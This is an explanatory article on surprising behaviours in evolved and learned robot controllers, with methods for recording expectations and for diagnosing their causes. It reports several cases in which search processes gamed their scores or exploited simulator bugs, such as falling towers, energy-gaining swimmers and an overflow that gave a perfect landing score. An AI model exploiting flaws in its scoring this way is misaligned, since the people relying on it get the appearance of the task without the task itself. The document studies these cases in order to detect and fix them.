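# Unanticipated behaviours in evolved and learned robot controllers

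## How robot controllers are programmed, evolved and learned

A robot's controller is the program or neural network that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can write one by hand, or they can define a score, such as distance walked, and have a computer search for a controller that increases it. An evolutionary algorithm, modelled on natural selection, keeps a population of controllers, varies them, and selects among them by their total score. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller using the rewards that follow its individual actions. Evolutionary robotics, the field that applies evolutionary algorithms to robots, emerged in the early 1990s.

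Both kinds of search sometimes produce behaviour that nobody expected, such as an odd gait that works or a trick that earns a high score without doing the task. These results raise three questions. Does evolution find behaviours that reinforcement learning or hand programming would not? Does novelty require its own mechanism, such as selecting robots that move differently from earlier ones, or does selecting for high scores produce enough of it? And what can an engineer claim about the safety of a controller whose behaviour no one designed? The answers depend on what the designers decided beforehand and what they left to the search, a division that a single task can illustrate.

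The task is to make a simulated six-legged robot, a hexapod, walk forward. Each leg has three joints, so the controller has to command 18 motors many times a second. Insects commonly use a tripod gait, in which the front and rear legs on one side and the middle leg on the other hold the body up while the remaining three swing forward. The two sets then swap.

### Writing the rules

A team that writes rules has to start from some idea of how walking works. *A Robot that Walks* (Brooks, 1989) describes a physical hexapod about 35 cm long and 1 kg in weight. It is simpler than the one above because each leg has only two motors, one to swing it and one to lift it. Its controller is a network of small state machines, each with a few registers and timers, that pass messages to one another.

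Every leg has five of these machines. One swings the leg forward whenever it is in the air, and another pushes it back down. A machine shared by all six legs adds up their swing angles and nudges the legs to bring the sum back to zero, so when a raised leg swings forward, the legs on the ground push backward and the body advances. The last machine controls when each leg lifts. If it triggers three legs together every 1.2 seconds, the robot walks in a tripod gait; if it triggers a different leg every 0.4 seconds, the steps ripple from back to front. These 32 machines are enough for walking, and Brooks added 25 more so that the robot could cope with rough ground, feel for obstacles with whiskers and follow people.

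The paper's subtitle is "emergent behaviors from a carefully evolved network", but Brooks evolved the network by adding layers by hand, without any search. The program contains no list of joint angles for a complete stride. The stride results from the reflexes acting together, so even in this hand-built controller the behaviour is not easy to work out from the code.

### One generation of evolution

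A team that uses evolution can do without most of that theory. It writes a controller with blanks in it, and a score. Parker, Asaro and O'Connor (2026), in *Decentralized Evolution of Hexapod Gaits with Independent Leg Controllers*, did this for a simulated version of Mantis, a very large diesel-powered hexapod. Each joint follows a sine wave:

θ(t) = A sin(2πft + φ) + O

Here θ is the joint's angle at time t, A is the size of the swing, φ is its timing within the cycle, and O is the angle around which the joint swings. The frequency f is the same for every joint and does not evolve. That leaves three parameters to evolve per joint, nine per leg and 54 for the whole robot. In one generation, the evolutionary algorithm chooses their values as follows.

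1. The program creates an initial population from random numbers. Parker and colleagues keep a separate population of 50 for each leg; the more usual arrangement is a single population of whole controllers.
2. It evaluates them. It draws one member from each leg's population, joins the six into a complete gait, and simulates the robot for 20 seconds. The score is the furthest distance the robot reaches along the forward axis, and all six leg controllers receive that same score. Fifty such trials make up the evaluation.
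3. It selects parents at random, with odds in proportion to score. A controller from a four-metre walk is twice as likely to breed as one from a two-metre walk.
4. It recombines two parents, so that the child takes some of its numbers from one and some from the other.
5. It mutates the child by making a random change at one point.
6. The children replace the old population, and the program goes back to step 2.

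Parker and colleagues repeated this for 3,000 generations in ten independent runs. Each leg's controller receives no information about the other legs, so any coordination comes from the shared score. A leg that trips its neighbours lowers the distance for all six.

Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, set out much the same loop and stressed that the designer need not assume anything about how the robot will achieve the wanted behaviour, provided the score covers that behaviour directly or implicitly. The hexapod's score, for example, has no term for balance, energy or the order of the feet, and a robot that lunges forward and then topples still gets credit for the furthest point it reached.

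Breeding from pairs of parents is one of several evolutionary methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Saaybi and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of evolution strategy that creates new candidates by adding random noise to a central estimate, scores them, and moves the estimate towards the better ones.

### One update of a reinforcement learner

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors*, trained a controller for a 25.5 kg hexapod, again with 18 joints. Their controller (called a "policy" in reinforcement learning) is a neural network. Fifty times a second, it takes in the joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and rotation, its previous command and a target velocity, and outputs a target position for every joint. The blanks are the network's weights, and there are far more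 than 54 of them.

The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Each update begins with the robot acting. During training, the network produces a range of possible commands with probabilities instead of a single command, so the robot keeps trying slight variations. Liu and colleagues run 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once. The robot receives a reward at every time step, not only at the end of the walk.

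The algorithm then estimates which actions did better than expected, using a second network, the critic, that predicts how much reward usually follows from a given situation. If one copy lifts its left middle leg a little higher than usual and then collects more reward than the critic predicted, the difference, known as the advantage, is positive. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable in similar situations and actions with a negative one less probable. The robot then acts again with the new weights.

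PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by much in one update, because a large change can ruin a working controller. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random controller 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, although the second average was negative only because of a very poor result on one task.

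Researchers using reinforcement learning can build many of their own ideas about how a robot should walk into the reward. Liu and colleagues reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and subtract penalties for bouncing, rolling, jerky commands, collisions and overloaded motors. They report that hexapods typically fail to develop a tripod gait with rewards designed for four-legged robots, so they added a third term that rewards movement resembling a set of precomputed tripod walks.

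Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem with a hexapod from Lenovo. Four-legged robots developed a trot without specific guidance, but under the same reward function the six-legged robot hopped, with all its feet leaving the ground together. They then added a reward for standing on exactly one tripod of legs at a time, and another term to even out the use of the two tripods, since otherwise the robot could hop on three legs.

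Rewards with many terms are now the norm in legged locomotion, according to *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), even though the method does not require anyone to prescribe joint paths or the timing of footfalls. In evolution, too, the more components a score has, the more it constrains the behaviour, as Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016) observe in *Evolutionary Robotics*.

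The three hexapods compare as follows.

| | Written rules | Evolution | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Six legs, two motors each | Six legs, three joints each | Six legs, three joints each |
| Sensor readings available to the controller | Leg forces, tilt, whiskers, infrared | None | Joint angles and speeds, body tilt and rotation |
| Score | None | Furthest distance forward in 20 seconds | Speed tracking, penalties, likeness to a tripod gait |
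| Simulator | None (physical robot) | Webots | Isaac Gym |
| Form of controller | 57 state machines | 18 sine waves of equal frequency | Neural network |
| Left to the search | Nothing | 54 numbers | The network's weights |

The columns differ in the form of the controller as well as the method of search. The evolved hexapod cannot react to a stumble because its sine waves take no input. This limit comes from the choice of controller, not from evolution, since Husbands and colleagues evolved neural networks that steered a robot by camera. Separate controllers for each leg can also be trained instead of evolved. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller* (2020) trained six separate networks for a hexapod, and they learned faster and walked better than one central network. If an evolved robot and a trained one walk differently, the difference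 may be due entirely to the form of their controllers.

### Why the search runs in simulation

On a real robot, 50 walks of 20 seconds in each of 3,000 generations would take about 35 days of continuous walking, not counting repairs, and that is only one of ten runs. Some early researchers used hardware anyway. Silva and colleagues report that in 1992 Lewis and colleagues loaded each evolved controller onto a real six-legged robot, and a human observer scored the result. Floreano and Mondada's work with the small Khepera robot took up to ten days of continuous evolution.

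Simulation avoids wear, damage and calibration drift, and it can run thousands of robots in parallel. NVIDIA (2025), in *Isaac Lab*, adds that rare and dangerous events such as high-speed collisions are hard to reproduce on real machines. It also credits its earlier simulator, Isaac Gym, with cutting training times from days to hours by keeping the entire training loop on a graphics processor. NVIDIA is describing its own product, but Liu and colleagues trained their hexapod in about 35 hours on a single graphics card. Hu and colleagues caution that faster simulators are often less physically accurate. The search fits the controller to the simulator's physics, including its errors, so the physical robot may walk differently than it did in simulation, or fall over. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap.

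### Evolving the body as well

All three teams worked with a body that was already designed. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) notes that people still design most robot bodies, even where reinforcement learning tunes the control. But an evolutionary algorithm can vary the body too. According to Silva and colleagues, Lipson and Pollack were the first to build a real robot this way, in 2000. They evolved a structure of bars together with its neural network in simulation, fabricated the fittest design by additive manufacturing, and attached the motors by hand.

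Evolving a robot's body and controller together is difficult because a new body needs a new way of moving. A mutation that lengthens the hind legs might be an improvement and still score badly, because the robot has inherited a controller suited to short legs. Researchers often use an outer evolutionary loop to propose bodies and an inner loop to learn a controller for each body before selection. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) does this for simulated soft robots on a five-by-five grid, which already allows more than 10^17 different bodies.

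The inner loop uses up simulation time, and whether it helps depends on how researchers measure effort. *Generational Replacement* reports a clear benefit when they count generations, but none when they count evaluations. An unexpected walk may also result as much from an odd body as from the controller, so it is simpler to start by studying surprises in robots with fixed bodies.

### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep changing

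When training ends, most teams freeze the controller, so its weights or wave settings stay the same for as long as the robot is in service. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice for humanoid robots and surveys the alternatives. It distinguishes a fast loop, lasting milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts without changing its controller, from a slow loop, lasting hours to months, in which experience from use changes the controller. "Evolving" in the title covers any lasting change of this kind, whether or not it involves a population or selection.

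A controller's behaviour can still change after its weights are frozen. The network of Liu and colleagues can infer the type of ground from the last five sets of sensor readings, so the same weights produce different steps on stairs and on a flat floor. Other designs freeze only part of the controller. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) keeps a humanoid robot's three-billion-parameter model frozen and trains a small additional controller to steer it. The frozen model alone put a screwdriver in a plate in two out of ten trials. It did better with the added controller after a 141-episode training session, but ten trials per condition are too few for a reliable estimate of the improvement.

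Test results for a frozen controller apply to the program that will go into service, but a controller that keeps changing may no longer match the version that was tested.

### Methods in use in 2026

Reinforcement learning in simulation, mostly with PPO, has become a widely used method for controlling walking robots, according to Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*. Engineered control is also still used, especially model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short time ahead using a simplified model of the robot's physics. Some teams combine the two. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion*, Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues (2026) use a learned policy to send gait and navigation commands to a predictive controller, which works out the movements. They have run this combination on a 120 kg robot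 with wheeled legs.

In research on robot arms and hands, many controllers instead learn from expert demonstrations, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains. In *Weights or Skills?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) see the field dividing between large frozen networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movement, and software agents that write and revise control programs.

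Evolution is less prominent in these surveys. Researchers still use it to study robot bodies and to find many different solutions, as in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026). A quality-diversity algorithm collects the best controller it can find for each of many kinds of behaviour. Some of the agents that write code also use evolution. Jena and colleagues found only a few very recent systems that combine evolutionary search over programs with feedback from the robot and a memory of earlier solutions, including ASPIRE, ENPIRE and RoboClaw.

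## Deciding what counts as an unanticipated behaviour

Whether a robot's gait counts as unanticipated depends on what the observer expected. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected stories from researchers who evolve robots, programs and digital organisms. They define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model, and they stress that this describes the experimenter's own experience. The same hexapod walk can therefore surprise one engineer but not another. Deciding whether it was unanticipated requires a record of what each engineer expected, which a video of the robot doesn't provide.

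People who wrote every line of a search program can still be surprised by what it does. Lehman and colleagues point to the well-known result in computer science that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them.

### Emergence and surprise

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) built a definition of emergence on the same idea but left out the observer. He considers systems made of many small parts that follow local rules. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from those rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Bedau knows of no way to find out whether a certain five-cell pattern grows forever except to run it and watch. The definition does not depend on what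 anyone knows, because a state is weakly emergent if no shortcut exists, even when nobody has looked for one. Some philosophers doubt this. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites Wilson's objection that "cannot derive" is itself a statement about knowledge, and tries to answer it.

Weak emergence, which covers behaviour that can be derived only by simulation, is a poor test of whether a robot's behaviour was unanticipated. The way feet strike and slip on the ground is hard to predict without simulation, so almost any gait of an 18-jointed hexapod probably qualifies, including the tripod gait everyone hoped for. The test also excludes some real surprises. One experimenter in the 2020 collection rewarded simulated creatures for the height they reached and sometimes got a motionless tower, a result anyone could have worked out from the scoring rule on paper.

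Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with the observer at its centre. It has three conditions:

- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language, such as sensor readings and motor commands.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system in a different language, such as "it follows walls".
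- Surprise: the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer.

Because people are easily surprised, the test proposed in *Design, Observation, Surprise! A Test of Emergence* depends on how long the surprise lasts once an observer tries to explain the behaviour. A robot programmed both to avoid obstacles and to seek walls ends up following walls, but this fails the test because anyone who knows the two parts can readily deduce the result. Simulated birds that flocked by three simple rules would have passed in 1987, but the same simulation could fail by 1999, according to the paper, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics. Bedau later left this test out of a classification of emergence, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, because it rests on the observer's surprise.

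Ronald and Sipper, two of the test's three authors, applied it to evolved robots in *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001) and gave the whole class the label. Wall-following is among the evolved behaviours they list, so it passes the test in an evolved robot even though it fails in a hand-built one. This is consistent, because the test measures how hard it is to get from a design to a behaviour, which is different from whether the behaviour defied expectations. They illustrate this with an imaginary litter-collecting robot that picks up 72% of the rubbish it finds. The engineer got the working robot they hoped for but cannot explain how its strange paths do the job, which Ronald and Sipper call "unsurprising surprise". The opposite also happens. A hexapod that gains distance by toppling forward would startle a designer who expected it to walk, but the designer would quickly understand how it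 moved.

A controller that nobody can explain may matter a great deal for safety, but whether a search produced something unforeseen depends on what people predicted, which is easier to check than how amazed they felt. Ronald and colleagues also recognised this, and suggested that an author who treats emergence as a departure from the observer's model would want to record the expectations beforehand.

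### Why memory is a poor record of what people expected

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as believing that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than it was before. The paper divides the bias into misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing the outcome was inevitable, and believing that one could have foreseen it. A surprising outcome can strengthen the bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation for it.

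A robot's surprising behaviour usually looks obvious once the team has explained it, for example by tracing an odd gait to a gap in the scoring. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this, and argue that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. That is fair for a report made on the day, but less convincing for a story told years later. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had drifted towards how well they actually did, by about a third of a standard deviation. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found the same drift in remembered expectations, even though participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards. People can therefore sincerely say they could not have foreseen an outcome and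 still misremember what they expected.

The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff found that people rated the results of experiments as less surprising when they already knew them. FORRT's replication register lists one successful repeat of that study, with 608 people (FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*). For Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment, it lists one successful repeat, with 890 people, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025 (FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*). Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, found little hindsight bias in 278 people, and speculate that they removed it by asking everyone to explain how the result might have gone the other way. A written forecast takes an afternoon, so a team can reasonably use one to guard against the bias without knowing how large it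 is.

### Recording predictions before the run

For the simulated hexapod, a team could proceed like this.

1. It fixes the controller, the score and the simulator. Then, before the first run, it lists the gaits it expects and gives each a probability per run: say 70% for a tripod gait, 15% for steps that ripple from back to front, 13% for a hop with all feet together, and 2% for anything else. A gait that falls under "anything else" counts as unanticipated.
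2. It records who made the forecast. Lehman and colleagues observe that seasoned researchers develop better intuitions about evolution, so a beginner's surprise is weaker evidence. The panel should include people who have used each method and have read the score line by line. Their confidence matters as well: as *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* argues, the surer people are of a belief, the more it should surprise them to be wrong, so an overconfident panel will report more surprises from the same robot.
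3. It chooses behaviour descriptors, a short list of measurements that tell gaits apart. The share of time each foot spends on the ground is a natural choice, but a tripod walk and an all-feet hop can both keep every foot down half the time. Adding the share of time with no foot on the ground separates them. Descriptors can also be too fine. Six feet with five bands each give 15,625 combinations, and almost every run would then look like a new gait.
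4. People who do not know which method produced which run sort the results into gaits. They work from the descriptors and from videos with the same robot model and camera angle. Two people should do this separately, so that the team can report how often they agree. They should also guess the method each time, because a perfectly regular sine-wave walk may give itself away.
5. It counts every run, including the dull ones and those in which the robot never walked.

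The probabilities make the forecast testable. If the panel is right that "anything else" has a 2% chance per run, there is a 33% chance of seeing at least one such gait in 20 runs, so one such gait does not refute the forecast. The chance of seeing three or more is about 0.7%, and if that happens the panel should admit that it misjudged the search.

### What "the other method would not produce it" can mean

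Suppose an evolved hexapod walks with a gait that the forecast did not include, and someone remarks that reinforcement learning would not have produced it. The remark could mean that reinforcement learning cannot produce the gait, that it very rarely does, or that nobody has seen it do so.

No number of runs can establish that a method cannot produce a behaviour, because that claim covers every possible run. It has to be supported by an argument about the controller or the algorithm. An argument about the controller can rule out a behaviour for both methods at once. For example, no search could make the Mantis hexapod's sine waves react to a stumble. When two methods search the same set of controllers, any gait that one finds is a setting the other could in principle reach. To establish that the other method cannot find it, someone would have to show that its updates never reach that setting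 from any starting point.

"Very rarely does" is a claim about a rate, so it is meaningful only when the score, amount of simulation and settings are stated. A learner that never finds a gait in a million time steps may find it in a hundred million. This is usually the most useful claim for an engineer, and the one that experiments can test.

Saying that a method "was not seen to" produce a behaviour is uninformative on its own, because the same is true of any method that nobody has tried. If the report also gives the number of runs and describes how people looked for the behaviour, readers can estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs.

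### Three runs out of twenty

Say the unexpected gait appears in 3 of 20 evolved runs and in none of 20 learned runs. That looks like a difference between the methods. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the method made no difference. In that case, the three runs with the gait could be any three of the 40, and the chance that all three are evolved runs is

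(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) ≈ 0.115

The opposite split, with all three among the learned runs, is equally uneven and likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.23. If the two methods were identical, a split this uneven would still occur in nearly a quarter of such experiments. The p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the team has not shown that the methods differ, nor has it shown that they are the same.

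The absence of the gait in 20 learned runs is also weak evidence that learning produces it less often than evolution. If each learned run has a probability r of producing the gait, the chance of missing it 20 times in a row is (1 − r)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.14, so at 95% confidence, 20 runs without the gait are compatible with any true rate up to about 14%. The evolved runs produced the gait 15% of the time, so the learner's true rate could be almost the same.

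| Evolved runs with the gait | Learned runs with the gait | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.23 |
| 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.047 |
| 6 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.026 |

If the proportions stayed the same, doubling the number of runs would be enough to detect a difference. Supporting "very rarely" takes many more runs. To show that the learner's rate is at most 1% at the same confidence, the team needs 299 runs in which the behaviour never appears.

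These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the team chose the gait before counting it. If the team watched all 40 videos and then picked the gait with the most uneven split, the p-value is too small, because with enough kinds of gait, some split will look uneven by chance. The team can correct for this by using those 40 runs only to form hypotheses, then counting the chosen gait in a new set of runs.

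The same three runs can thus be good evidence of a surprise, by refuting a panel's 2% estimate for such gaits, without being good evidence of a difference between methods, since a learner might have surprised the panel just as often. Finding out whether the methods differ in this respect requires a controlled comparison on the same robot.

### The 2020 collection as evidence

Most discussion of surprising evolution relies on anecdotes instead of counts. The largest source used here is the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Its organisers sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They selected 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author. The accounts are first-hand, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked.

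The collection is strong evidence that such surprises happen. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an evolutionary search can exploit a fault in a simulator, and the collection has several. The cases are also too varied to have all come from one careless laboratory or one bad piece of software.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" concludes that surprise in digital evolution is common, "rather than a rare exception". Its collection of anecdotes cannot show how common surprises are, because the organisers asked for surprises and nobody counted the runs that went as expected. Ninety surprises among 1,000 projects would be 9%, and among 100,000 projects less than 0.1%. The collection also has no control group, because the organisers asked people who work on evolution about evolution. It therefore cannot show whether reinforcement learning or hand programming would have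 surprised its users less.

Lehman and colleagues reasonably reply to part of this by arguing that the ordinary literature leaves out surprises. They give three reasons. Many scientists consider subjective experiences such as surprise to be outside science. The surprising result often had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way, so the team fixed the bug and moved on. And by convention, articles present the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Many surprises therefore probably went unrecorded, though we cannot tell from this how many. The same pressures presumably affect people who publish about reinforcement learning, so a shortage of surprises in their papers would be weak evidence that learned controllers behave as expected.

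The authors suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but acknowledge that this would still depend on self-reports. They also consider measuring experimenters' physiological signals while they work, but expect this to be expensive. Also asking survey respondents how many experiments they had run would at least supply the missing total needed to estimate the rate of surprises per experiment.

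## Finding the cause of a surprise in an evolved controller

An unanticipated behaviour can have any of three causes, and each calls for a different response. If the score rewards something other than the task, the team has to rewrite the score. If the simulator gets the physics wrong, the team has to repair it. Behaviour that scores highly through either fault, without doing the intended task, is an exploit. If the robot does the task within the rules but in a way nobody thought of, the behaviour is a valid surprise, and the team may want to keep the controller.

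### Replaying the controller

The team can usually find the cause by replaying the saved controller, with no further evolution, and asking two questions.

1. Does the behaviour survive in a more accurate simulation? A simulator moves the world forward in small jumps of time, or time steps. Halving the step costs computing time but should make little difference to a real gait. The team can also switch to another physics engine, or check that the robot never gains more energy than its motors supply.
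2. Does the robot do the task? Someone who knows the task and its rules, but has not seen the score, watches the video and decides.

| Survives better physics? | Does the task within the rules? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Faulty simulator |
| Yes | No | Faulty score |
| Yes | Yes | Valid surprise |

Walking is sensitive to small disturbances, so even a sound gait will not follow the same path after the time step changes. The team should compare scores over several replays instead of looking for an identical walk. To confirm the diagnosis, it should repair only the suspected fault and replay the controller. If the diagnosis is right, the score should fall to an ordinary level. Rerunning the whole search instead tests whether the repaired set-up has another exploitable fault.

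### When the score is at fault

In 1994 Karl Sims described simulated creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and neural networks evolved together. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims first scored walking by average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping the creatures would evolve limbs or snakelike movement. Instead, they became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

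A rigid tower 10 m tall has its centre 5 m above the ground, and after it topples, its centre lies about 5 m to one side. Over ten seconds, that is an average of half a metre per second without any muscles. The fault was in the score, where falling counted as walking. A more accurate simulation would not remove the behaviour, because a real tower would fall in much the same way.

Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the test. The simulation first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so a creature that started off balance fell before scoring began. Later runs produced creatures that shuffled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms, and some that rocked forward by wagging an appendage in the air. These odd gaits count as doing the task because Sims had asked for any kind of movement over land.

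The repair does not prevent every version of the trick, since a tower that stood stably on a flat base could still push itself over once the test began. When scoring swimmers, Sims gave extra weight to speed late in the test so that one initial push would score less, and the same weighting would lower the score for a single fall. The hexapod that was scored on its furthest point forward has a milder form of this problem, because its body is fixed and it cannot grow taller to fall further.

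Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator, and had to fix the score more than once. The original score was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced the motionless tower mentioned earlier. If the small jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it reaches a height of about 14.5 cm. A motionless block 29 cm tall gets the same score, and a taller one scores higher.

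Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. A tower could no longer score well by standing still, because its bottom block stayed at the bottom. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and seemed to have improved their jumps nearly tenfold. Krcah found out how by watching them. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top, like a head. It kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first, and swung the foot high into the air.

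Both scores rewarded the height of a chosen point on the body. A tall enough body can raise almost any such point without jumping, by standing up if the point is near the top or turning over if it is near the bottom. Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If the program recalculates which part is lowest at every moment, a tower scores zero and a toppling pole scores very little, because some part of it is nearly always close to the ground.

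Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to adopt an adversarial mindset and look for ways an agent could exploit harmless-looking design choices. For a jumping score, that could mean spending a few minutes before any run working out the simplest body that would score well. Krcah's tower is easy to predict this way, but the somersaulting pole is much harder, so it is still necessary to watch the results, which Lehman and colleagues recommend doing regularly.

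### When the simulator is at fault

Another of Sims's jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code. When the creature touched the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. A better way of scoring jumps would not have prevented this, because the creature had jumped by any reasonable measure of height. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions a video of outtakes showing unexpected methods of cheating, so the evidence for exploits in this project does not rest only on people's memories.

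The swimmers found a different error. Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator at first used Euler's method, which takes the speeds and forces at the start of each time step and treats them as constant until the step ends. This works well for slow movements. In a rapid back-and-forth movement, though, the forces change a good deal within one step, and the method overshoots at every turn. An undamped spring gives an idea of the size of the effect. At each step, Euler's method multiplies the spring's energy by

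1 + (2πfΔt)²

where f is the number of oscillations per second and Δt is the length of the step. With 1,000 steps per second, a spring that oscillates once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, which is easy to overlook. One that oscillates ten times a second gains about fiftyfold. Some of the swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and used the free energy to move through the water at unrealistic speeds.

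Halving the time step reduces the fast spring's gain from about fiftyfold to about sevenfold but barely changes the slow spring's behaviour. A replay with a shorter step should therefore slow a twitching swimmer sharply and leave a paddling one nearly unchanged. Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step accordingly. After Sims fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

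In a later project, the robots could affect the length of the time step. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots on a grid with room for 1,000 small cubes. Some cubes swelled and shrank by 20%, like muscle, and others were passive, either soft or stiff. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten cycles of swelling and shrinking.

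To save computation, the simulator used a rule of thumb to choose the time step. It treated robots with many cubes as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps. Lehman and colleagues describe how the robots evolved to have only a few cubes, and so were simulated in long time steps. During a long step, the lowest cubes could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. Repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

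A direct test for this exploit is to simulate one of the tiny robots with the fine time steps that a large robot would get. If it stops drifting, the time step was the cause. The team repaired the simulator by increasing damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size, and changing how the time step was calculated, which reduced how far cubes could sink. Vibration alone would not have been enough for a diagnosis, because in the Jitter, one of the gaits that Cheney and colleagues published, a robot moves forward by bouncing its rear section up and down.

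In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable wound on two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. After failing to find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he checked the simulator. Some controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed to zero. The program calculated zero stress on the aircraft and pilot from zero force, and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed both.

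A shorter time step might not have exposed this fault, but a hand calculation would have. An aircraft that lands at 60 m/s and stops within 100 m has to decelerate at an average of at least 18 m/s², nearly twice the acceleration of gravity, so a record in which it stops with almost no force on it cannot be right.

The same reasoning applies to Sims's creatures and the soft robots. They gained more energy than their muscles had supplied, while the aircraft lost its kinetic energy without the cable doing the necessary work. Comparing the change in energy with the work done can reveal a fault even when nobody knows where in the code to look, but it does not catch every fault. In the video game NERO, evolved robots walked up vertical walls with a peculiar wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine. A robot's legs could in principle supply the energy for such a climb, so the energies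 might balance, and someone would have to watch the robot to notice that it has nothing to hold on to.

### When the surprise is valid

A robot can also find a valid solution because something has gone wrong. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor was not working, so it could not turn directly towards targets far to one side. Instead, the arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia carried the whole robot round a little. It repeated this movement until it reached the target.

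The dead motor was a bug, but it made the task harder, and the arm still touched the target. If the team repaired the motor and evolved new controllers, the whipping would probably disappear, because turning directly is easier. That would not make the whipping an exploit, because the arm did not get its score from the bug.

However, the trick would work on a real arm only if friction in the dead joint held the base still against gentle pushes and gave way to hard ones. Without friction, each swing of the elbow out and back would leave the base where it started. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the simulator models friction in that joint realistically. Replaying the behaviour with different friction settings would be more informative here than replaying it with a shorter time step.

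In another experiment, Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, to build a collection of controllers that let a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then deliberately disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push the box about clumsily. In some solutions, the arm pushed the box towards its own base and then swept the gripper across the table so fast that the impact forced the fingers open around the box. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

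This solution is valid if the rule was that the controller may not command the fingers. But if the aim was to study pushing without grasping, it defeats the purpose of the experiment, and the team would have to weld the fingers shut or stop counting boxes that leave the table. A team that writes down the rules along with its forecast can settle this before seeing the video. Here too the physics needs checking, since the solution depends on how stiff the simulated fingers are when something hits them.

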